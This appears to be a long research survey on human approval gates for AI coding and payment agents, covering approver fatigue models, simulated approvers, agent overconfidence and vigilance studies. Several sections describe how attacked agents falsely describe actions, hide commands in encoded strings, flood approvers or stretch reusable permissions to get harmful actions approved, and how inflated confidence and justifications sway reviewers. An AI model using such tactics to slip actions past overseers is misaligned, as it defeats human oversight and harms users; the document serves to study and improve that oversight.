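FALCON treats the allocation of work as a constrained Markov decision process, in which each decision changes the situation for the next and the whole sequence must stay within a budget. The system assigns each case to the expert or the classifier based on the case and the expert's load, which goes up by one when the expert is given a case and stays the same when the classifier answers. The system earns a point for each correct final answer, and training penalises it when the expert's share of the cases leaves a set range. Two equally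 hard cases can therefore be assigned differently, depending on how much the expert has already done.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from four image collections: everyday objects, colon tissue slides, microscope images of mouse bone, and photographs labelled by emotion. It simulates the experts, with curve parameters drawn at random for each session. The score is accuracy averaged over every division of the work, from all-human to all-AI. FALCON scored highest on all four, beating the next best method by 3.0 percentage points on everyday objects and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the others.

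FALCON's lead grew as the experts' fatigue became more severe. When the researchers trained each method on one fatigue pattern, FALCON's lead on everyday objects was 0.8 points for an expert who stayed above 80% accuracy, 3.8 points for one with ordinary fatigue and 5.0 points for one who fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. This is expected, because the simulator made the experts tire and the competing methods had no measure of load. The comparison shows how much a system can lose by ignoring fatigue if people tire in this way.

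Zhang and colleagues also gave the simulated expert for the colon slides a decline reported for radiologists reading mammograms, from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best, but no person took part, so the check only shows that FALCON can handle a curve of this shape. The original data come from Cowley and Gale (1997), *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance*. Radiologists in a national self-assessment scheme read a set of test films, and their performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes. The 78% and 66% are rates of correct recall, which measure how often radiologists called back a woman who needed further tests. The simulation uses them as overall accuracy and so adds a rise in false alarms that these figures don't contain.

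### An approver with a limited capacity

Turan uses a simpler curve and applies it to an approval gate. The approver's reliability r, the probability of catching a dangerous action, is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the approver's capacity, the number of requests they can review before their reliability, r, starts to fall. Up to that point they catch every dangerous action. Each further request lowers r by two percentage points, to a floor of 20%. With C = 25, the 60th request is 35 past capacity, so r = 1 − 0.02 × 35 = 0.3, and the approver misses 70% of the dangerous actions that arrive at that point. From the 65th request onwards, they miss 80%.

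The simulated approver reviews some or all of 125 coding-agent actions. Turan labelled 42 of them as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked, and counts the last two groups (83 actions) as dangerous. The set is deliberately hard and includes 54 ambiguous actions, such as installing a package, and 23 disguised or adversarial ones, such as a delete command hidden in an encoded string. A guard made of fixed rules and a language model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the gate escalates every action that scores at or above a threshold.

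To choose a threshold, Turan first assigned a cost to each outcome:

| Label | Agent acts without asking | Gate asks the approver |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these penalties and no fatigue, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. The guard separated dangerous actions from safe ones so poorly that, to send every dangerous action to the approver, it also had to send nearly every safe one. The 50-to-1 ratio also favours escalation, and Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would change the best threshold.

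When approvers tire, a dangerous action can get through either because the gate never escalated it or because the approver missed it through fatigue. Raising the escalation rate reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second, so the share of dangerous actions that get through falls at first and then rises.

| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through when everything is escalated |
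|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation therefore favours a gate that asks selectively over one that always asks. It doesn't favour removing the gate, since all of the dangerous actions would then run.

### Why more review can let more through

Most of the rise on the right-hand side of the U follows from the formula. With C = 25, the average miss rate over 125 requests is about 52% if the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the session, close to the 57% that Turan reports. Over 80 requests, which is 64% of the set, it is about 36%. Reviewing only 80 requests is safer than reviewing all 125 if those 80 include at least 63 of the 83 dangerous actions. Choosing 80 at random would include only about 53, so selective asking is safer only if the guard is reasonably good at ranking actions by risk.

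A marginal calculation makes the condition clearer. Suppose the gate adds one request near the start of a long session. Every later request moves back one place. For the 40 requests on the sloping part of the curve, this makes each bad action two percentage points more likely to get through. If a share p of those requests are bad, the addition costs 40 × 0.02 × p = 0.8p catches. If the added request has a probability q of being bad, a fresh approver gains q catches by reviewing it. The addition therefore reduces safety when

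q < 0.8p.

If 4% of the other requests are bad, a request with less than a 3.2% chance of being bad is better left out. In this model, adding requests that are as risky as the rest never reduces the number of catches, but adding safer ones can. The factor of 0.8 is one minus the floor, so the condition would be much harder to meet (q < 0.4p) if the approver's reliability never fell below 60%. A request added at the very end can only help, because no other requests come after it.

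Turan acknowledges that the U-shape follows directly from assuming that the approver gets steadily worse. The simulation can show what happens if approvers tire this way, but it isn't evidence that they do.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) finds a similar tradeoff by varying what the gate requires approval for. Its simulated approvers include some who skim or believe the agent, and one who becomes more likely to approve with each prompt in a ten-task session. The paper measures how often attacks on the agent succeed over 21,840 trials. With its central fatigue setting, attacks succeed in 62% of sessions when the gate requires approval for nothing, 35% when it requires approval for everything, and 31% when it requires approval only for payment amounts and new payees.

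When the gate requires approval for every action, the attack success rate is 35%, and every successful attack has got past the approver. Under the narrower policy the rate is 31%, but 25 of those points come from actions that the gate allows without approval, and only 6 come from the approver's mistakes. The rested approver makes far fewer errors, but the gaps in the gate's coverage offset most of that gain. A policy that closed some of those gaps without adding many prompts would do better than either.

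Kodathala and colleagues don't recommend the narrower policy on this evidence, because the ranking of the policies changes with the fatigue parameters, which are guesses. They are right to be cautious, since the difference is only four points and an approver who tired a little more slowly could put "ask about everything" ahead. Having some gate beats having none by much more, at least 27 points in the central setting.

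The load on an approver is not always accidental, since someone who wants a bad action approved can deliberately provoke a flood of requests.

### How well the curves fit people

Turan's simulated approver makes no mistakes when fresh, unlike real approvers. If a fresh approver instead caught 80% of dangerous actions, and fatigue reduced that in the same proportions, the best escalation rate would not change, because every catch rate would shrink by the same factor. But Turan's figures for danger let through are too optimistic. With C = 25, the 80% approver would let through about 54% at the best escalation rate and 66% with everything escalated. That gap is 12 percentage points, down from 15 with Turan's approver.

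The assumption that approvers don't recover has a much larger effect. In FALCON the load falls only between sessions, when it resets to represent a night's rest. Turan's load only rises. If the approver with C = 25 instead took a break after every 25 requests and came back fully rested, then by the same formula they would review all 125 actions without a miss, and the U-shape would disappear. So when a simulation of a working day leaves out breaks, much of its result comes from that omission.

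*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) looked for fatigue in records of real work. Among 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 small images, only 18 lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of the session, and half of those had failed the attention checks. Some workers recovered, including one who fell to about 15% accuracy mid-session and then returned to the starting level. The images were easy and the sessions short, so this is weak evidence about approvers who spend an afternoon reading shell commands, but it does suggest that not every approver declines steeply.

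Mou and colleagues also used a study of trainee radiologists, whose draft reports matched the final versions less closely as the day went on. The match partly recovered after midday breaks, though less so towards the end of the week. When Mou and colleagues scaled this pattern to individual radiologists' accuracy, the changes were too small to affect which cases a system should hand over, so assuming constant accuracy would have led to the same decisions. To test their method usefully, they amplified the changes within each day sixfold for one group and threefold for another.

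The largest field study, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), followed 360 experts reading mammograms from more than a million women in the English screening programme. The share of cancers the experts caught did not change over 200 cases read without a break. However, the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. A break of 20 minutes or more partly reset the call-back rate.

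In one arm of the trial behind the data, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, and both called back fewer women as they went on, so easier cases later in the session cannot explain the drop. The experts' ability to tell cancer from no cancer (sensitivity in the signal-detection sense) stayed the same, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that their threshold for calling women back shifted. The extra women called back early on had only minimal signs of cancer, and no longer calling back such women led to few or no missed cancers.

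The fall in the recall rate corresponds to a threshold shift of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. For an approver with a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 1, that shift would raise α from 16% to 21%. For Turan's approver, α rises from 0% to 80% over 40 requests.

Approvers of AI agents may still tire. The mammogram readers were specialists doing their main job at their own pace, with breaks when they chose, whereas a developer may get a permission prompt in the middle of other work. Only experiments on people approving agents' actions can show whether their catch rate falls and by how much. A fatigue simulation should therefore include a run with a flat curve and one with breaks, to show how much of the result depends on the decline.

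### Disagreement over which actions are risky

"Danger let through" also depends on who decides what is dangerous. In Turan's simulation, Turan alone labelled the actions. The three language-model reviewers had an overall kappa of only 0.52, mostly because the pragmatic reviewer disagreed with the other two. Its kappa with them was 0.42 and 0.47, while the cautious and strict-compliance reviewers had a kappa of 0.71 with each other. The reviewers' majority view matched Turan's label for 74% of the actions.

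Turan's labels mark 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, the cautious reviewer's mark 80, and the pragmatic reviewer's mark only 38. The base rate of dangerous actions is therefore 66% under Turan's labels and 30% under the pragmatic reviewer's. Both are far above the few percent one might expect from an agent in ordinary use.

The labels affect the fatigue result as well as the totals. Whether an extra request helps depends on how its risk compares with the risk of the others, and both change with the labels. By the pragmatic reviewer's standard, many of the gate's requests are unnecessary, so the best escalation rate is probably lower than 64%. Rerunning the simulation with each reviewer's labels would show how much lower, and it would take almost no work because the guard's scores are already on file.

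A careful approver might well accept an action in the middle category, "needs approval", such as deploying to a test server. Turan's curve still counts the action as danger let through if the simulated approver fails to catch it. The curve also gives it the same weight as a missed action that should have been blocked, although the cost table puts the two at 5 and 50. This category contains 52 of the 83 dangerous actions, so the 42% and 57% are not shares of harmful actions that a good approver would have stopped.

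Disagreement can also look like fatigue in data from real approvers. Someone who accepts an action that the experimenter labelled dangerous may be tired, or may tolerate more risk. Risk tolerance should be much the same at the tenth request and the hundredth, so an experimenter who shuffles the order of the actions can look for fatigue by checking whether α rises with position, however high it is overall.

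### Which way a tired approver errs

Turan's simulated approver and the one in Kodathala and colleagues' sweep both accept requests when tired. This modelling choice fits the usual view that approval fatigue gradually leads to rubber-stamping, but a tired person could also refuse anything that looks complicated, guess, or leave the request for later.

One simple way to code these is to let a share s of requests go unread, with s growing as the load increases. The approver handles the remaining requests with the error rates of a fresh approver, α₀ and β₀. If unread requests are accepted, the error rates become

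α = s + (1 − s)α₀ and β = (1 − s)β₀.

If unread requests are refused, the extra term moves to the other side:

α = (1 − s)α₀ and β = s + (1 − s)β₀.

An approver who guesses adds s/2 to both α and β, instead of adding s to one of them. FALCON's expert is closest to this guessing approver. When it makes a mistake, it is equally likely to choose any of the incorrect labels. With only two labels, accept and reject, α and β both equal 1 − w, so they rise together.

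The table shows the results of the three codings for an approver with α₀ = 25% and β₀ = 5% who leaves 70% of requests unread. The expected loss per proposal is again based on a base rate of 4%, $1,000 of harm from a bad action and $20 lost for each good action rejected, and excludes the cost of review.

| Approver | False-accept rate α | False-reject rate β | Expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fresh | 25% | 5% | $10.96 |
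| Tired, accepts unread | 77.5% | 1.5% | $31.29 |
| Tired, guesses | 42.5% | 36.5% | $24.01 |
| Tired, refuses unread | 7.5% | 71.5% | $16.73 |

The same amount of inattention causes almost twice the loss when the approver drifts towards accepting requests as when they drift towards refusing them. A safety test that measured only harm would rate a tired approver who drifts towards refusing above a fresh one, although an agent that had 71.5% of its good actions rejected would finish very little work. Experiments on fatigue therefore need to report both how often the approver accepts bad actions and how often they reject good ones.

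The evidence is mixed on whether tiring reviewers accept more or flag more. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) defines the vigilance decrement, the classic effect of long watch-keeping, as either fewer targets caught or fewer false alarms as time passes. Both are shifts towards accepting, and the English mammogram readers shifted that way too. But in a study of 197 radiologists that Mou and colleagues cite, the false-alarm rate rose from about 17% in the early morning to 28% in the late morning. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers thought the radiologists had become more risk-averse and were flagging an image if they had any doubt. That study compared times of day, not numbers of cases read, so it is weaker evidence about load.

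Approvers can also drift in different directions. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. They found that 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change. The code may have improved over the seven months studied, so the shift towards approval isn't necessarily fatigue. But a simulation that makes every approver drift towards approval leaves out people like the 28% who became less approving. Drawing the direction separately for each simulated approver would be more realistic, and would show whether a few approvers accept nearly everything even when the average approval rate looks moderate.

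The simulation needs a waiting time that grows with load, separate from the error rates, and a rule for what the agent does while it waits. If the gate rejects requests that go unanswered for too long, a slow approver has the same error rates as one who refuses unread requests, with s as the share that time out. If the agent waits instead, the error rates stay the same but the agent loses time. Delay can also rise along with approval. Among Yu and colleagues' reviewers, approval rose while the median time from the opening of a request to its review went from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This may reflect a growing backlog more than slower reading, but a waiting agent is held up either way. A single tiredness setting that moves the approver from accepting to refusing can't reproduce this pattern.

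## Simulated approvers who skim or believe the agent

An approver's errors can depend on what a request shows as well as on how many requests came before it. To simulate this, a test has to make each decision depend on the request's content, and therefore on the agent that wrote it.

### Approval as a function of confidence and warning signs

Let c be the agent's stated confidence that an action is right, and let w be the number of visible warning signs, such as a recipient the user never mentioned. If P is the probability that the approver accepts, a logistic model sets

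ln[P/(1 − P)] = b₀ + b₁ ln[c/(1 − c)] − b₂w.

The left side is the log-odds of approval, which is 0 when the decision is a coin toss. Three coefficients describe the approver:

- b₀ is baseline trust, the log-odds of approval when the agent states 50% confidence and there are no warning signs.
- b₁ is sensitivity to confidence. At 0, the approver ignores how sure the agent sounds. With b₀ = 0, b₁ = 1 and no warning signs, the approver accepts with probability c.
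- b₂ is vigilance, the amount by which each warning sign lowers the log-odds.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, estimated the first two coefficients from an experiment with 200 people. Participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. They then saw an AI's answer about which colour was most common, with its confidence as a percentage, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so the stated confidence was the only clue. At the start, the average baseline trust was 0.60 and the average sensitivity was 0.69, so people treated a stated confidence of 50% as about 65%. The task had no warning signs, so b₂ could not be estimated from it.

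### One approver, two agents

Suppose an approver has b₀ = 0.60, b₁ = 0.69 and an assumed b₂ of 3. Two agents each propose 1,000 actions, of which 40 are bad, and every bad action carries one visible warning sign. The agents state either 99% or 69% confidence in each action. The first agent is calibrated, so 1% of its actions at 99% confidence and 31% of those at 69% are bad. The second states the same confidence as the first on good actions but states 99% for every bad one.

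| Type of action | Chance that the approver accepts | Calibrated agent | Overconfident agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad, 99% confidence | 68% | 9 | 40 |
| Bad, 69% confidence | 14% | 31 | 0 |
| Good, 99% confidence | 98% | 891 | 891 |
| Good, 69% confidence | 76% | 69 | 69 |

The approver accepts about 10 of the calibrated agent's bad actions and 27 of the overconfident agent's. The false-accept rate α is therefore 26% with the first agent and 68% with the second, while the false-reject rate β is 4% with both. The approver is the same in both cases, so α depends on the agent as well as the approver. It also depends on the display, and would be 81% with the calibrated agent and 98% with the overconfident one if the prompt hid the warning signs. A developer who measures α with one model and then switches to a more assertive model behind the same gate needs to measure it again.

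People show the same pattern, though less strongly. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to identify cities from photographs with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. For one group of 42 people the AI's stated confidence averaged 70%, and for another it averaged 80%. The first group followed wrong advice 28.2% of the time and the second 41.3%. Only 26% of the second group noticed that the AI was overconfident.

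In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about the overconfidence and gave them feedback during ten practice tasks. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence, and participants followed wrong advice 31.6% of the time. But they also followed correct advice less often, and the AI improved their accuracy no more than it had without the warning. In the logistic model, this looks more like a fall in baseline trust than better judgement about individual answers.

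### Confidence with and without information

An agent can be overconfident and still give useful signals. Suppose it inflates its confidence in every statement by the same amount on the log-odds scale, but is still more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones. An approver can then cancel the inflation exactly by lowering b₀.

People can learn to discount an AI's inflated confidence. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, people whose AI had inflated confidence accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials, compared with 48% for people whose AI had standard confidence. In the last ten of the 50 trials, the rates were 19% and 18%. In the fitted model, a person compares each outcome with the probability they had expected and adjusts both coefficients in proportion to the difference. Baseline trust in the overconfident AI fell from 0.62 to −1.9.

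This learning was possible because participants found out after every trial whether the AI had been right, and because the confidence scores were so informative that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Approvers of agent actions often get much less feedback. A rejected action never runs, so they may not find out whether it was bad, and the damage from an accepted one may appear much later.

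Agents' stated confidence may also contain very little information. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had coding agents attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked a second agent using the same model to review each finished change and estimate the chance that it worked. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but only 22% of its changes worked. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates averaged 73% when 35% of its changes worked, and Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61% when 27% worked.

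For an approver, the overlap between the estimates for successes and failures is a bigger problem than the high averages. In a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure, the success had the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, where 50% is chance. If both sets of estimates follow bell curves of equal width, that is a sensitivity (d′) of at most 0.3. The confidence scores in Li and Steyvers' experiment had a sensitivity of 4.

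Newer models may do better, and success at a programming task differs from the safety of a single action. But *Wired for Overconfidence (2026)* also found that, on factual questions, the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. With agents like these, an approver would do best with b₁ near zero.

Lowering baseline trust is a poor remedy when confidence is uninformative. In the worked example, the approver could bring α for the overconfident agent back to 26% by reducing b₀ by about 1.8, but this would raise β from 4% to 16%.

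Asking for a more critical self-assessment may not help either. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate, the share of failed changes to which it gave an estimate of 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the estimates fell by about the same amount for successes and failures, so they became less inflated but no more informative. For the other two models, they fell further for failures, though with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

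Making a simulated agent overconfident can also change its accuracy. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) built a calibrated AI assistant by drawing a confidence between 50% and 95% and making the advice right with that probability. For the overconfident version, they displayed the same kind of number but made the advice right with a lower probability, drawn from between 50% and the number shown. This is easy to program, but it lowered accuracy from 71% to 64% in the sequences they used. To hold accuracy fixed, a simulation should first decide whether each action is good or bad and then draw the confidence, as Li and Steyvers did.

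Baseline trust can also vary within a session. Srinivasan and Thomason asked doctors to make a diagnosis, see the AI's and then decide whether to switch to it. Where the two disagreed and the AI was wrong, doctors accepted its diagnosis 26% of the time when they had just reported high trust in it, and 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These are correlations, but they suggest letting b₀ depend on how recent requests turned out.

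### What a justification adds

Agents usually give reasons for an action, and these can influence an approver even without a confidence score. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge the same answers to questions about images with and without an explanation arguing for each answer. With a plain justification, the models' rejection rate fell by 12.7 percentage points for wrong answers and 10.7 points for right ones.

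In signal-detection terms, the judges' threshold moved towards acceptance by 0.39 standard deviations, with no clear change in how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Arguments written to be persuasive were no better at getting the judges to accept than plain ones. The content did matter, since generic text with no reasons specific to the question moved the judges slightly towards rejection. The eight open-source models were the most affected. Two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

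*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a similar test on people, with 25 in each condition. Participants judged an AI's answers to university-entrance problems that most of them could not solve. Some saw only the answer, some saw a justification for it, and some saw arguments for and against it.

| Approvers and what they saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
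|---|---:|---:|
| Models, answer only (Cai and colleagues) | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Models, with justification | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| People, answer only (Palod and colleagues) | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| People, with justification | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| People, arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% |

Palod and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that one-sided justifications persuade people without informing them. The justification raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by only 3.8, which could easily be chance with about 100 judgements of each kind. At face value, sensitivity rose from 0.16 to 0.44, so the justification may have helped people a little. Sensitivity was higher, at 0.54, when people saw arguments on both sides, but people who read the model's full reasoning did about as well. The study is too small to rank the formats.

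Other research on people has mixed results. *Beyond the Steeper Curve (2026)* reports that, in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were right. In *AI, Take the Wheel (2026)*, a study of people answering questions with AI help, stated confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Reasons that an approver can check against something on the screen probably help more than reasons taken on trust.

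A simulation can represent a justification as an extra term in the log-odds. Cai and colleagues' averages imply a value of roughly 0.65. Adding this term for the calibrated agent in the worked example would raise α from 26% to 36% and lower β from 4% to 2%. The estimate comes from models judging pictures, so it is only a starting point for approvers of agent actions, but setting the term to zero assumes that the agent's reasons have no effect.

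### Four approvers reading the same request

Kodathala and colleagues simulated four approvers who differ in what they read, in addition to the one who tires:

- The comparing approver checks the whole display against the action that the user's task implies and rejects any mismatch.
- The detail-missing approver reads only the main fields, such as the recipients and the amount, and overlooks each kind of difference with a set probability. For example, this is 20% for a slightly altered email address and 5% for a plainly different web host.
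- The careless approver accepts 30% of requests unread and compares everything in the rest.
- The believing approver decides from the agent's description whenever the prompt includes one.

The comparing approver and the detail-missing approver fit the logistic model with b₁ = 0. The comparing approver has a very large b₂, and the detail-missing approver has a smaller b₂ for each kind of warning sign. For the believing approver, b₂ is zero as long as the agent's text is on the screen. The careless approver works like the tired approver who accepts unread requests, except that the unread share, s, stays at 30%. Improving the display cannot bring this approver's α below s.

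Kodathala and colleagues chose all these probabilities themselves. There is little evidence about the right value of s. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully. About half did not say so, but they may skim requests rather than accept them unread.

The choice of approver largely determines the results. In one experiment, which covered 609 combinations of a user task and an attack, agents under an attacker's control gave false descriptions of what they were about to do. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the comparing approver saw only the agent's text, and 3% of the time when it saw a display built from the actual call. The 3% were all actions that the gate allowed without asking.

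The same display made no difference for the approver that believes the agent. Attacks still succeeded 54% of the time because the agent's description still appeared next to the accurate one. Removing the agent's text lowered the rate to 5%.

The effect of such a display on people probably lies between these results. If a fifth of approvers believed the agent and the rest compared everything, attacks would succeed about 13% of the time with both texts on the screen. Nobody has measured what share of human approvers believe the agent. Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 language models as approvers, and removing the agent's text changed almost nothing for these models.

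The comparing approver is close to an always-correct approver, since it knows what the right request would look like and only the display can fool it. Kodathala and colleagues call it circular and treat it as an upper bound. People do much worse. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 people to approve or deny agents' actions. Even the group whose display stated the action's combined effect approved 24% of the unsafe actions.

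Some simulated approvers cannot be persuaded because their decisions don't depend on what the agent says. The one in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* applies its rules to the listed actions, the time, the user's persona, earlier decisions and a trust state, but not to the agent's message. This design suits tests of whether agents ask for permission at the right moments, but it cannot show whether an agent gets bad actions approved by describing them attractively.

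The detail-missing approver let more attacks through when the display was incomplete. In tests where the agent described its actions honestly, attacks succeeded 6% of the time with the full display and 20% with one that showed only the payee and the amount. In a separate set of scripted scenarios with false descriptions, the full display reduced attack success from 100% to 10%. The full display put the details on the screen, though the approver could still miss them.

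None of these approvers rejected a harmless action in 97 ordinary tasks, so their β was zero with every display. The experiment therefore leaves out the possibility that approvers who see more will find more to object to. The language models did refuse some harmless requests when they saw the fuller display.

Reusable permissions show most clearly how the choice of approver can reverse a conclusion. Kodathala and colleagues' gate let the approver tick a box to allow similar actions later, within fixed limits that included keeping the same recipient. They tested an agent that tried to use such a permission for a different recipient. The detail-missing approver let this through 20% of the time without the option. With it, the rate was zero, because the gate enforced the limit on recipients and the approver no longer had to notice the change. For the careless approver, the option raised the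 rate from 30% to 70%, because one unread approval now also covered later actions.

Each of these rates comes from only 20 trials, and the 20% and 30% are the error probabilities that Kodathala and colleagues assumed. The reversal is still plausible, because a reusable permission replaces several decisions with one. This helps if the approver reads that one request properly and would have made mistakes on the later ones, but does harm if the approver doesn't read the request. A developer who simulated only one of the two approvers would have reached a clear recommendation about reusable permissions, but simulating the other would have reversed it.

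## Laboratory experiments on people checking automated systems

The error probabilities in these simulations are mostly guesses, but since the 1940s psychologists have measured how well people check machines. Their experiments suggest how many requests an approver might leave unchecked. They also show that α depends on how rare bad actions are, and none of the simulated approvers accounts for this.

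### Following an aid that sometimes fails

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and named the button to press. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

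Of 100 events, the aid did not announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Missing an event because the aid doesn't announce it is called an error of omission. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Following a wrong instruction that other available information contradicts is called an error of commission.

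At an approval gate, a person makes an error of commission by accepting a bad action even though the prompt shows what is wrong with it, so the 65% is an estimate of α. An error of omission is more like trusting the gate to flag every problem and overlooking a bad action that it let through without a prompt.

Judging by the overall scores, students without the aid made almost no mistakes at the six events where the aid gave wrong instructions, so the gauges and map were easy to read. If any student who checked them would have noticed that an instruction was wrong, students with the aid left about 65% of its instructions unchecked, more than twice the 30% that Kodathala and colleagues assumed for their careless approver. Students who don't check an instruction have no evidence about whether it is right, so not checking mainly reduces sensitivity. Students responded correctly to 94% of the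 events with right instructions, and combining this with the 65% gives a sensitivity of about 1.2.

The aid still improved performance overall, from 83.7 to 88.7 correct responses out of 100. The published abstract states that students without the aid did better, but this is true only of the events where the aid failed, not of all 100. The aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it worked and lowered it by about 52 when it failed. If those effects stayed the same, the aid would reduce overall accuracy if it failed on more than about 20% of events.

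The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they thought that 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%.

To find out why, Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine that a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. Each question stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. The students generally chose the more reliable source and, on average, did not favour the computer. Skitka concludes that people in the flight task had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking at them and discounting what they saw. On this evidence, the careless approver is more realistic than one who believes the agent over an accurate display. But choosing between two stated reliabilities on paper is much easier than checking gauges while steering.

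### Competition for attention

The students in the flight task had to divide their attention between steering and checking. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how much this division matters. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system dealt with engine faults, some of which it missed. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one. Overall, the constant group detected about a third of the failures and the variable group about four fifths. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

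A developer who gets permission prompts during other work is in the first situation, and a dedicated reviewer with a queue is closer to the second. Anyone simulating an approver should therefore specify what else the approver is doing.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed these failures to how people allocate attention. Someone with several tasks shifts attention away from whatever the automation appears to be handling, and each uneventful period reinforces the habit. They found the effect in experts as well as novices, and neither practice nor instructions reliably removed it.

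People can also look at information without attending to it. In experiments by Manzey's group, some participants opened every reading they needed to refute a wrong diagnosis and then accepted the diagnosis anyway. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. So how long an approver keeps a prompt open is poor evidence that they properly checked it.

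Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because someone with limited time should check a reliable instrument only occasionally and will therefore miss some of its failures. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly argue that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe the causes of these errors and lead to ineffective remedies. The same argument applies to approval gates, where skimming may be sensible if bad actions are rare and easy to reverse.

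### Time on watch

Norman Mackworth first measured the vigilance decrement in his clock experiments, published in 1948. Watchers followed a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps and pressed a key when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 16% of double jumps in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and 26% in the second. Over the next hour the miss rate rose only to about 28%.

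Researchers still disagree about why people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on. In many watch-keeping tasks false alarms fall along with detections, which suggests that watchers raise their threshold for reporting a signal. Parasuraman reported in 1979 that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other events, also fell when events came quickly and watchers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that much of this apparent loss of sensitivity is an artefact, because false alarms are often too rare to fall any further. McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signal to separate these explanations, and in 2021 they found evidence of a higher threshold, a loss of sensitivity and lapses of attention.

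If a shift in the threshold caused all of the decline in Mackworth's clock data, the shift was about 0.4 standard deviations, twice that of the English mammogram readers. Turan's simulated approver declines far more steeply than Mackworth's subjects did. A curve that drops by about ten percentage points early and then levels off would match the clock data better.

Mackworth also found that watchers' performance did not decline when they alternated half-hour spells with rest, and that telling watchers whether they had caught each signal largely prevented the decline. It is easy to give approvers breaks, but harder to give them this kind of feedback.

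Watch-keeping experiments are a limited guide to gates, because a permission prompt usually stays on the screen until someone answers, whereas Mackworth's double jump vanished at once and could be missed in a moment's inattention. An approver cannot miss such a prompt by looking away, but can still answer it without thinking.

### When bad actions are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for tools in cluttered images similar to X-rays of luggage. They varied only how often a tool was present.

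| Images with a target | Targets missed |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In follow-up experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity changed searchers' threshold for reporting a target, not their sensitivity. Searchers became readier to say that nothing was there, so false alarms fell as misses rose.

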